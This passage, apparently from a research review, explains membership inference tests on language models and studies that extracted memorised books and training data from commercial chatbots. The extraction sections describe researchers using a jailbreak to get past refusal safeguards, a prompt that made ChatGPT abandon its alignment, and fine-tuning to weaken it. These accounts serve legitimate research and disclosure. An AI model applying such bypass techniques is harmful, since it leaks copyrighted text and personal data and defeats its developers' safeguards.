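They reasoned that a new text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns a low probability, while a training text contains fewer. They set K to 20.

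The reference ratio subtracts the same average under a model that did not train on the text:

reference ratio = loss score under the target − loss score under the reference model

It is called a ratio because a difference between logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. Here is a made-up example, treating each word as one token:

| Token | Probability, target | Probability, reference |
|---|---|---|
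| The | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| ferry | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| reached | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Skopelos | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| early | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The target's loss score is −3.09. With K at 40, Min-K% averages the scores for "ferry" and "Skopelos" and gives −4.26. The reference model's loss score is −3.27, so the ratio is 0.18. Both models assign "ferry" the same low probability, so the difference comes entirely from "reached" and "Skopelos".

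Carlini and colleagues introduced the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which uses many reference models. In its full form, some of these models are trained on the text and others are not, and the attacker works out which group the target model resembles more. The zlib score takes less compute because it uses ordinary file compression in place of a reference model. It compares the target model's loss on the text with the text's compressed size, since predictable text compresses well.

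### Benchmarks that classifiers could solve without the model

To test Min-K%, Shi, Ajith and colleagues needed texts that they knew were either in or out of a model's training data. They built WikiMIA from Wikipedia event pages, with 394 from before 2017 as members and 394 from after the start of 2023 as non-members. Min-K% reached an average AUC of 0.72 across five models, compared with 0.67 for the loss. Hubble's random design later improved on WikiMIA.

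They then applied the test to GPT-3, using 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised and 50 first published in 2023. They got an AUC of 0.88 and chose a threshold, which they used to test excerpts from 100 copyrighted books in the Books3 collection. For nearly 90% of the books, the test flagged more than half the excerpts as training data.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, measured how much such differences between members and non-members give away. They built classifiers that looked only at the texts and never consulted a model. On all eight benchmarks they tried, these did better than the best published attack. Five of the results:

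| Benchmark | Measure | Best published attack | Classifier without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Books, GPT-3 | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one later month | Members found at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, one month against the next | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
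| Gutenberg books | Members found at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Some of the classifiers were very simple. On WikiMIA, one that labelled a page a member if it mentioned no date from 2023 or later beat the best attack. On the first arXiv benchmark, Das and colleagues labelled as a member any paper that cited nothing from 2022 onwards. Narrowing the date gap between members and non-members to one month reduced the difference between them but did not remove it, partly because GPT-4 came out in the second month and papers began to mention it.

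GPT-3 may well have trained on the Books3 titles. But the threshold behind that finding came from comparing older books with newer ones, so some books may have been flagged because of their age.

A flawed benchmark does not show that an attack fails, so Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, tested Min-K% more directly on the Pythia models, whose developers had set aside some text from the same sources as the training data. When they compared Wikipedia text from the training data with Wikipedia text that had been set aside, the AUC fell to about 0.5. They then replaced WikiMIA's older pages with other Wikipedia text and compared it with WikiMIA's pages from after 2023. The AUC was 0.7, although the models had trained on neither group.

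Researchers still use the disputed design. *Gap-K%* (2026) tests a new score partly on WikiMIA. Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, built an updated version that compares Wikipedia events from 2015 and 2016 with events from 2025. They did so because companies retire old commercial models, and the replacements may have trained on the older benchmarks' non-members. But a gap of nearly a decade gives a classifier even more differences to use in telling the two groups apart.

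Results on fine-tuned models can also mislead. In *Pop Quiz Attack*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) turn a text into multiple-choice questions, treat correct answers as a sign that the model was trained on the text, and report an average AUC of 0.873. They had fine-tuned the models on small collections that included the member texts, so the figure does not apply to pretraining.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a better benchmark, built on OLMo 2, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a US research institute. The researchers matched members and non-members on vocabulary, and on date and quality where they could. A classifier that looked only at the words then scored 0.50, the same as chance. Of 15 attacks that need no labelled examples, the best was the old zlib score, with an average AUC of 0.68. Detection improved as the models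 grew from 1 to 13 billion weights, then levelled off at 32 billion. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs moved by as much as 0.42, enough to make a useless attack look effective.

### Whether such a test can prove anything

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, researchers from ETH Zurich and the University of Waterloo argue that even with better benchmarks, membership inference cannot provide sound evidence that a commercial model was trained on a particular text. To convince a judge, an author has to show that the model would rarely behave as it does if the developer had left their text out. Measuring that false-positive rate requires training the model again without the text. Outsiders cannot do this because they do not know the rest of the training data and could not afford the training.

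Authors could use other texts instead, but each choice has a problem. Newer texts differ from older ones, as the benchmarks showed. Texts from just before and just after a model's cutoff date are more alike, but then an author can test only work published around that date. The developer may also have collected the website a year before the cutoff, in which case none of the suspected texts were in the training data.

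Maini and colleagues suggested using unpublished drafts. Their method, dataset inference, tests a whole collection:

1. The author supplies published texts and unpublished ones of the same kind, and splits each group in half.
2. A trusted third party with access to the model's probabilities computes many membership scores for every text.
3. On the first halves, a simple linear model learns which scores separate the two groups.
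4. On the second halves, a statistical test checks whether the combined scores still differ.

With 1,000 passages, this method detected training data from every part of the Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia, with p-values below 0.1. It produced no false positives when neither group of passages had been used in training. However, a p-value of 0.1 is a loose standard for accusing someone of training on a document.

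The critics raise two objections to drafts. A finished article is usually more polished than its drafts, so a model may assign it a higher probability even without having trained on it. Publication also changes the rest of the web. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" had been as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on Wikipedia but none of the novels would still assign the published version a higher probability, because so many other pages mention Harry Potter. Besides random marks such as copyright traps, the critics accept as evidence of training watermarks that subtly favour certain words and long passages that a model reproduces.

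*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* measures how often near-duplicates cause false flags. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on news stories and calibrated LiRA to wrongly flag 1% of stories absent from the training data. When the model had trained on a near-duplicate of an absent story, LiRA flagged the story 99.7% of the time. If only a tenth of absent stories had such near-duplicates, the overall false-positive rate would be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99.7%, or about 11%. The researchers recommend claiming only that a model trained on the story or something very like it. That claim would satisfy many authors, but it does not establish where the developer got the text.

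*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) partly answers the critics. Its method identifies a set of texts as training data while limiting the expected share that are wrongly identified. This limit still depends on having suitable non-members, meaning texts that were not used in training.

### Rerunning AI2's training

With a fully open model, researchers can compare a model that trained on a document with one that did not, which the critics called impossible for commercial models. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, published in October 2026 by a team at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, makes this comparison using OLMo 2 1B, a model with 1 billion weights. AI2 had pretrained it on 4 trillion tokens and then put it through mid-training, a shorter stage on 50 billion tokens of selected text.

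The KTH team repeated only the mid-training. It started from the version AI2 had saved just before that stage and reconstructed the exact order of the data, which depends on a published random seed. It then replaced about 0.2% of the 4,096-token chunks with its own documents. The team compared the resulting model with AI2's released model, which was trained from the same seed. It calls the released model the exact counterfactual because it shows what the model would have been without the inserted documents.

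The documents came mostly from arXiv, Wikipedia and the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. The team sorted them by source, length and how well the model already predicted them, then paired adjacent documents. A coin flip decided which document in each of the 7,814 pairs went into the training data. Hubble also relies on random insertion, but in this experiment nearly all the documents were real text, and the training followed a developer's official recipe.

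The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents in which the model trained once on one document and never on the other. To check this, the team searched 8.3 tebibytes of AI2's data and discarded documents that shared at least 40 consecutive words with that data.

For each document, the team calculated the gain, which is the reference ratio with AI2's model as the reference, then subtracted the gain of the document left out from the gain of its inserted partner. The average difference was 0.0221 per token, meaning that training on a document once raised the probability of a typical token by about 2.2%. The inserted document had the larger gain in 85.4% of pairs. The effect is small, but there are enough pairs to be sure it exists.

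### One document at a time

The effect was far too small to identify most individual documents. The table shows how much depends on the reference model.

| Reference model | AUC | Members found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| None, loss | 0.519 | 1.4% |
| None, Min-K% | 0.527 | 1.3% |
| AI2's version from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% |
| AI2's run with another random seed | 0.745 | 3.7% |
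| Exact counterfactual | 0.767 | 3.8% |

Guessing would find 1% of members at that false-positive rate. The best attack without a reference, which accounts for how uncertain the model is at each position, reached only 0.566. Attacks of this kind mostly measure how hard a text is to predict, and the pairing had removed differences in difficulty. This may be why they did better in *OLMo-Detect*, where the researchers matched the texts in other ways but not by difficulty.

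The attack missed 96% of members even with the exact counterfactual, which is a better reference than any real attacker could get. If one document in 20 were a member, only 17% of the documents it flagged would be members. The team also tried to identify individual members while keeping the expected share of false identifications to 5%. It could not identify any with the plain ratio, even when half the documents were members.

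Two refinements improved detection. The first divides each document's ratio by an estimate of its noise, so that a steady gain across many tokens counts for more than an erratic one. This raised the share of members found from 3.8% to 8.8%.

The second sets a separate threshold for each type of document, which raised the share to 16.5% with the plain ratio and 31.4% with the refined one. Separate thresholds helped because arXiv papers made up 90% of the inserted tokens, and training on them also made the model better at predicting other arXiv papers. Papers that the team had left out gained 0.0421 per token, nearly twice the effect of training on a paper itself. A single threshold has to be high enough to exclude most of those papers, so it misses members of other types. With separate thresholds, the plain ratio found 52.0% of the Stack Exchange posts but only 5.5% of the full arXiv papers.

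Members were easier to distinguish from non-members among Stack Exchange posts than among papers because the posts' gains were more uniform, though not much larger on average. Scoring more text helped, but going past a paper's first 4,096 tokens added almost nothing.

### Why a collection is easier

The difference in gain within a pair averages 0.0221, but it varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.0309. The noise is therefore larger than the effect, and one pair settles very little. When a researcher averages over n pairs, the effect stays the same but the random variation partly cancels out:

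noise in the average = 0.0309 / √n

| Pairs | Effect | Noise in the average | Effect ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0221 | 0.0309 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.0221 | 0.0155 | 1.4 |
| 13 | 0.0221 | 0.0086 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.0221 | 0.0031 | 7.2 |

The average must be at least 1.64 times the noise to keep the chance of wrongly accusing a developer at 5%. With one pair, it will usually fall short. With 13 pairs, the expected average is 2.6 times the noise, and the test succeeds about four times in five. The KTH team confirmed this by repeatedly drawing 13 pairs from its results and found a success rate of 81%.

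A false accusation rate of one in 20 is too high for a lawsuit. By the same calculation, lowering it to one in 1,000 would require a little over 30 pairs, still a modest number for a newspaper or a prolific blogger.

Averaging over more documents removes random variation between them, but not an error they all share. Stack Exchange posts that the team had left out of training gained 0.0066, so comparing left-out arXiv papers with them gives a false effect of about 0.0355, which is larger than the real one. When the team made this comparison with 13 such papers, the test wrongly identified them as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

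Dataset inference therefore seems sound in principle, but it depends on the quality of the author's non-members. The choice of reference also matters. With AI2's run from another seed as the reference, the test needed 14 pairs, almost as few as with the exact counterfactual, while with the version from before mid-training it needed 87.

### Repetition, forgetting and post-training

The effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies. For arXiv papers, it rose from 0.0232 with one copy to 0.7258 with 32. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test detected 6% of papers with one copy, 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight. Each level above one copy had only about 100 pairs, so one or two non-members set the threshold and the percentages for those levels are rough. They still suggest that a widely copied article is a much better candidate for a test than one that appeared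 once.

Forgetting was harder to see because, at the end of mid-training, documents from early in the stage were about as detectable as those from late in it. But the team had also saved the model every 1,000 updates, and in these versions detectability rose sharply after each document went in, then declined. For documents in the first 4,000 updates, the effect peaked at 0.0843 and 21% of it remained. For those after update 20,000, it peaked at 0.0217 and 82% remained, which leaves about 0.018 in both cases. The effect peaked higher for the early documents because the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights, falls to zero over the stage.

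Hubble recommends placing sensitive text early in training, based on results for repeated texts in models trained from scratch. But in the KTH experiment, early placement gave single documents no extra protection. A developer would need to know how the learning rate changes over a run before relying on early placement.

Post-training did not remove the evidence either. The team put both models through AI2's full post-training recipe, which uses example answers, preferences between answers and rewards for correct solutions. Afterwards 89% of the average effect remained, though the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697. Individual results shifted considerably. The AUC for Stack Exchange posts, for example, dropped from 0.962 to 0.745. A developer who wants a guaranteed limit on how well any membership test can do would need differential privacy.

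### How far the results reach

The experiment covers one small model and one training stage. The KTH team lacked the resources to repeat pretraining on 4 trillion tokens, so the results may not hold for documents that a model saw during that much longer stage. Larger models probably retain more from one exposure, as Hubble's did, but the KTH experiment did not test this.

The team chose only the reference ratio in advance. It added the noise adjustment, the separate thresholds, the collection tests, the analysis of forgetting and the post-training comparison after fixing its protocol. Researchers who try many analyses will find some that look good by chance. This is a small concern for the collection result, which is based on the average and spread of thousands of pairs, but it matters more for the separate thresholds, some of which depend on a handful of non-members.

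Some conditions also favoured detection. Every inserted document began at the start of a chunk, and the team later scored it from that same point. The team also had the text in the form the model trained on, whereas an author rarely knows which form a developer collected. When the team scored the PDF text of 271 arXiv papers that had been inserted as LaTeX source, the effect was only about a third as large as with the LaTeX.

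Other conditions made detection harder. The team inserted thousands of documents together, which caused uneven shifts in related text and added noise that a single document would not have. It also trained on 16 GPUs rather than the 256 AI2 had used, with slightly different software settings, which may account for part of the shift.

An author with a complaint against a commercial chatbot has neither the token probabilities nor a close reference model. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a method that works without the token probabilities. The author fine-tunes the model on part of a collection of texts, which some companies allow for a fee, and checks how much its answers on the rest change. The change tends to be larger if the model had already trained on the collection. To judge whether the change is large, the author still needs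 similar texts that the model has never seen.

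## Extracting books from commercial chatbots

Outsiders who cannot see a chatbot's token probabilities can still study what it writes. If it reproduces page after page of a novel, they can suspect, even without a membership score, that the developer trained on the novel's text. In 2025, researchers at Stanford and Yale tried to extract books from four commercial models and recovered almost all of the text of some. Earlier work on commercial chatbots had extracted much shorter passages.

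### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and other researchers extracted training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with public weights but unreleased training data. They prompted it with short snippets of web text, then searched Google by hand for its output. They confirmed about 600 memorised passages, or roughly 0.00001% of the training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that the number was so low mainly because checking by hand was slow, and that the attack had extracted far more memorised text than had been confirmed.

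Nasr's team automated the checking by searching training text for any run of at least 50 tokens that a model had produced. For fully open models, it searched the actual training data and found that between 0.2% and 1.4% of the tokens they generated belonged to such runs. For models with undisclosed training data, it searched nine terabytes of text merged from four public training collections.

ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, seemed much safer. With similar prompts, copied passages made up only 0.02% of its tokens, compared with 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a presumably comparable OpenAI model. Alignment training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to be a helpful assistant and to refuse some requests, seemed to have nearly solved the problem.

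The team then found a kind of prompt that made ChatGPT drop its conversational style and produce memorised text 150 times as often. The researchers extracted more than 10,000 different training examples for $200. The longest was over 4,000 characters, and some of the output contained personal information about dozens of people. Alignment training had made the text less likely to appear but had left it in the weights, so a developer who tested only with ordinary prompts would have badly underestimated how much training data could be extracted.

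A later version of the work, published at the ICLR conference in 2025, reached the same conclusion by a different method. Cooper, one of its researchers, describes it in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026). Javier Rando, who also worked on the training data for Apertus, fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service to weaken its alignment training. The altered model then produced parts of *New York Times* articles that OpenAI had trained it on.

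### Whole books in open-weight models

These studies counted fragments from anywhere in the training data, so they give little information about how much of a particular book a particular model has memorized, which is what an author wants to know. In 2025 Cooper and colleagues set out to measure this in open-weight models, where they could calculate the probability of any passage. They drew on Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers have used for training. *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, the team's summary of the project, covers 200 books and reports enormous variation between models and between books.

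The largest models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. Using beam search, the team got it to reproduce the whole Harry Potter book nearly word for word. Companies do not offer beam search for their commercial models, and they add refusals and output filters, so it was unclear whether anyone could extract a whole book from a commercial chatbot.

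### How the book test works

For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They could see only the models' text output and did not know what was in the training data. They mostly used the paid APIs rather than the chat apps.

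The measurement has two phases. In the first, the researchers give the model a short passage from the start of a book and ask it to continue. They score the reply from 0 to 1 by how closely it matches the book's real continuation, and move to the second phase only if the score is at least 0.6. They then ask the model repeatedly to continue, until it refuses, it signals that the book has ended, or they reach a fixed number of requests. They supply no more of the book after the opening passage, so any further text from the book has to come from the model.

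Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the opening passages when asked directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 had safeguards against this, which the researchers overcame with a jailbreak.

The output can run to 100,000 words and drift in and out of the real text, so the team needed a measure that tolerates small slips but ignores chance matches. It calls this near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall:

1. Software finds every run of identical words that appears in the same order in the book and the output.
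2. It joins runs separated by at most two words, then discards anything shorter than 20 words.
3. It joins what remains across gaps of up to ten words, then discards anything shorter than 100 words.
4. It adds up the matching words and divides by the length of the book.

nv-recall = matching words in the remaining blocks / words in the book

Suppose a book has 1,000 words and the output shares five runs of text with it, of 60, 70, 45, 30 and 5 words. One word differs between the first two runs, eight words differ between the second and third, and the last two runs are far from the rest. In the first round, the software joins the runs of 60 and 70 words into a block of 130 and discards the run of 5. In the second, it adds the run of 45, making 175, and discards the run of 30. The nine differing words do not count, so nv-recall is 175/1,000, or 17.5%.

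nv-recall is a strict measure because it ignores any block shorter than 100 words, whereas researchers usually accept a match of 50 tokens, about 37 words, as evidence of memorisation. It can also miss passages from the book that the model produces in the wrong order.

### What came out

All four models reproduced thousands of words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | nv-recall | Longest block, in words | Requests to continue | Cost of the second phase |
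|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 31 | $1.37 |

An appendix to the paper gives slightly lower figures for the same runs, at 92.3%, 74.0%, 69.0% and 3.9%. The difference does not affect any conclusion.

GPT-4.1's 4.0% still amounts to about 3,200 words. The run ended when the model refused to continue past the first chapter, so the figure mostly reflects where it refused. The researchers recovered more text from several books when they restarted at the beginning of each chapter and kept trying after refusals. They report those results separately because this method required more effort and more of the original text.

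The team tried 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright in the United States. The table shows nv-recall for eight of the others.

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 97.5% | 9.4% | 14.8% | Not run |
| *1984* | 95.5% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| *Frankenstein* | 94.3% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
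| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 10.1% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| *Beloved* | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced four books almost completely. *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein* are in the public domain, while *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel are under copyright in the United States. The copies were imperfect, and the *Gatsby* output, for example, included long stretches of the novel more than once.

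Near-complete recovery was the exception, however. In 34 of the 45 runs in the paper's detailed results, the team recovered less than a tenth of the book. The researchers had also mostly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised heavily, so a random sample of novels would probably have yielded much less. But a small percentage of a long book can be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that the team recovered from Grok 3 came to about 3,700 words.

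Much of the remaining output was new text in the book's style. When asked to continue *Beloved*, Claude produced more than 100,000 words, of which fewer than 2,000 counted as matches. The researchers noticed that this kind of text often reused a book's characters, plot and themes. It may also matter to authors, because copyright can cover more than exact wording, but the team did not measure it.

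#### The control book

As a control, the team used *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on 31 July 2025, months after the developers had stopped collecting training data for these models. All four models failed the first phase on it, as they should if the test detects memorised text. The second phase never ran on an unseen book, so the evidence that the long matches were memorised is their length, since no model would write thousands of words of an existing novel by chance.

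All four models also failed the first phase on *The Duchess War*, a romance novel that is in Books3. A failure is therefore poor evidence that a developer left a book out of the training data. The model may have trained on the book without memorising it, or memorised parts that this test did not cover.

#### What it cost

The Harry Potter run on Claude was expensive because each request included the conversation so far. The run processed 29 million input tokens to produce 118,000 output tokens. For most books, a run on Claude cost over $100, while one on Gemini usually cost less than $1.

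The low figures leave out the cost of finding settings that worked. The reported Gemini run on Harry Potter cost $2.44, but the team spent $171.26 on all its second-phase runs with that model and book. Somebody who already knew the settings would pay only $2.44. But the researchers accept that there are easier ways to pirate a book, and their results matter more as evidence of what the models contain than as a new piracy threat.

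### Why the figures are no ranking

Ahmed and colleagues wanted to find out whether extraction was possible at all, so they adjusted the test to each model to get as much text out of it as they could. For this reason, they repeatedly warn against concluding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had memorised the most or that GPT-4.1 was the safest.

The researchers used a jailbreak on two models but not on Gemini or Grok, where it might also have extracted more text. They allowed up to 600 requests for most books with Claude, but 300 with Gemini. They set a different reply length for each model, partly because of the companies' output filters. Some Grok runs ended early because xAI's servers returned errors. Most of the published figures come from the single run that recovered the most text.

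Gemini's results depended heavily on the settings. The team tried nine combinations of settings on the first Harry Potter novel and used the best one for every other book. The 76.8% figure for that novel therefore comes from settings tuned on the same book, and those settings were not always the best for the others. A fair comparison would need many runs per book and equal effort on every model.

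Comparing books within one model is safer because the settings mostly stayed the same. Claude's 95.5% for *1984* and 2.0% for *Beloved* suggest a real difference in how much of each book the test can extract. But the team made an exception for *The Hobbit*, allowing Claude 1,000 requests because it was still producing text.

The chat apps may also behave differently from the APIs. In an early trial, the researchers extracted the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* from the ChatGPT website, which they could not reliably do through the API. The reported figures may therefore understate what ordinary users could have obtained.

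### Newer models and ordinary use

All four models date from 2025, and nobody appears to have published the same test on their successors. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning can make models reproduce long passages of copyrighted books, but it too used models from 2024 and 2025. Cooper disputes its estimates of how much of each book the models had memorised.

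In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 widely cited results on 20 models released up to September 2026. They found that 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened considerably, including susceptibility to jailbreaks. The book extraction figures may well have fallen too, but that would not necessarily mean that the models had memorised less. ChatGPT's history suggests that better refusals and filters can reduce extraction while leaving just as much text in the weights, and larger models tend to memorise more.

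*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* tested whether open models copy training data without a deliberate attempt to extract it, using no prompt or only a generic one. The longest copied passages were typically material such as software licences, code and standard notices, though one model also produced Bible passages. The best available figure for a commercial chatbot comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in the result. In a lawsuit brought by news publishers, it told the court that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, as PayAuthors reported in *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). This suggests that few users receive copied articles, but people rarely ask a chatbot to recite its training data, so the figure is weak evidence of how much a determined person could extract.

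Both kinds of evidence could matter in court. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and expect judges to ask how easily someone can extract a work from a model.

### Disclosure and the researchers' legal position

Both teams that attacked commercial chatbots warned the companies before publishing. Nasr and colleagues discovered the ChatGPT flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and allowed 90 days for a fix, the usual period in software security. Ahmed and colleagues notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on 9 September 2025 and also waited 90 days. All except xAI acknowledged the report.

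The later warning had no clear effect. By the end of November, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat app, but companies regularly retire older models, and nothing links the removal to the report. When the 90 days ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

A 90-day disclosure deadline suits programming errors, because a company can write a fix and send it to everyone. Memorised text is much harder to remove, as the unlearning tests on Hubble showed. Within three months a company can realistically add a filter, train the model to refuse more firmly or withdraw it, and the first two would leave the book in the weights. The deadline therefore gives companies time to block a particular extraction method, but removing the memorised text has to wait for the next model.

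Warning a company does not protect researchers from legal action. Terms of service commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards, so a test that needs a jailbreak may be a breach of contract. The company could sue, or close the account and end the study. In the United States, researchers may also face liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not bring charges under that law for good-faith security research. But the policy binds only federal prosecutors. It also describes such research as work on security flaws, and it is debatable whether a chatbot's ability to recite a novel is a security flaw.

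Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their models in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find. Such a promise would help most with studies like this one, because a company defending copyright lawsuits has an obvious interest in the result. It would not protect researchers from claims by authors and publishers, whose books they also have to copy.

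Ahmed and colleagues limited that second risk by keeping their copy of Books3 on a university computing cluster and using it only for research. They printed short excerpts from protected books and released full comparisons only for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, so outsiders can inspect the output for those two public-domain books but have to rely on the team's figures for *1984* and Harry Potter, the books that matter most in the copyright dispute.

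## When reproduced text proves memorisation

When a chatbot writes thousands of consecutive words of a published novel, few people doubt that it memorised them. But many studies of memorisation rely on much shorter matches, which a good model might produce because the words are predictable. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) write that some researchers mistakenly count predictable text as memorised, while others mistakenly dismiss extraction as evidence because models can also produce text that was never in their training data.

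### Two ways to get it wrong

The simplest example of the first mistake is to ask a chatbot to repeat a sentence, such as Cooper's example of the opening line of the first Harry Potter novel. The chatbot will repeat it correctly, but only because the line is in the prompt. Cooper and colleagues tried this on a larger scale with the chat version of OLMo 2 32B, using the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia articles. The model repeated exactly 70.1% of 3,000 openings from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 openings written after its training ended. Because the two rates are nearly the same, the first is no evidence of memorisation, but a test of only the first group would not have shown this.

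Serious methods can fail in the same way. Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed counting a text as memorised if software can find a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. With a slightly looser definition of success, Cooper and colleagues used a 14-token prompt to get Llama 2 13B to produce a famous 17-token line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". But they also succeeded with a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training, using a 22-token prompt that contained several of Brunson's words. The model may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but success with this method does not show it.

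Cooper makes a similar objection to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a study that fine-tuned models to recite books. The researchers gave each model a summary of an excerpt and collected 100 attempts to write out the excerpt. They counted every run of at least five words that matched any part of the book, excluding runs also found in the summary. On this measure, some models had memorised 85% to 90% of a book. But five words is far below the usual standard of about 37, and a summary that supplies the names and events in order makes short matches more likely. In 24 of the 243 tests, the reported figure was between 20% and 51%, although no single reply matched its excerpt for more than 20 words.

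Cooper accepts that the study's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real extraction, but doubts the headline percentages because the researchers never ran the same procedure on books published after the models' training. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on artificial stories instead of real books, it still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*. They described this as near-zero extraction, but in their main results the same score would mean the model had memorised a fifth of the novel.

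The second mistake is to conclude too much from experiments like that of Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, whose models completed texts that the researchers had deleted from the training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that near-duplicates of the deleted texts could have remained in the data, so the models may have memorised those. The disagreement is partly about what counts as having seen a text, since Cooper and colleagues count a text as seen if the training data contained a nearly identical version.

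### The matched comparison

To avoid both mistakes, Cooper and colleagues compare texts from the training data with similar texts that the model cannot have memorised:

1. Choose the candidates, which are texts that were, or may have been, in the training data.
2. Collect controls, which are similar texts from outside the training data. They should match the candidates in source, format, length and anything else that affects how predictable they are.
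3. Score every text in the same way, with the same model, type of prompt and settings. The usual score is the probability that the model, given the start of a passage, will produce the rest.
4. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate before looking at the scores, and use the control scores to set the matching threshold.
5. Claim memorisation only for candidates that score above the threshold.

If the prompt asks the model to repeat a text, the controls score as high as the candidates. The threshold is then just as high, and no candidate clears it.

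Statisticians call this procedure a conformal test. It gives each candidate a p-value:

p-value = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

Here N is the number of controls. With 99 controls, the p-value is the candidate's rank among 100 texts, divided by 100. If the five highest control scores are 0.30, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02, and a candidate scores 0.06, three controls score higher, so the p-value is (1 + 3) / 100, or 0.04. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-highest control score, 0.02, and the candidate passes. At 1%, the threshold is the highest control score, 0.30, and the candidate fails.

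The test works because an unseen text chosen in the same way as the controls is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 5% chance of ranking in the top five and passing at the 5% level. A candidate that ranks above all 99 controls has a p-value of 0.01, the lowest p-value possible with 99 controls, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 999.

This guarantee covers one candidate at a time. A researcher who tests 5,000 unseen texts at a false positive rate of 0.1% should expect about five false claims. The rate is also an average over the sets of controls the researcher might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the true rate is at most 0.18% for 95% of such sets.

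### Short and long endings on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the comparison to the base version of OLMo 2 32B. The candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated from January 2021 to December 2023, when the model's training data ends. The controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. The researchers gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and had it continue by always picking the most probable next token. They then checked whether the continuation matched the real text exactly.

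| Length of ending | Reproduced, from training data | Reproduced, unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 65% | 58% |
| 10 tokens | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.02% |

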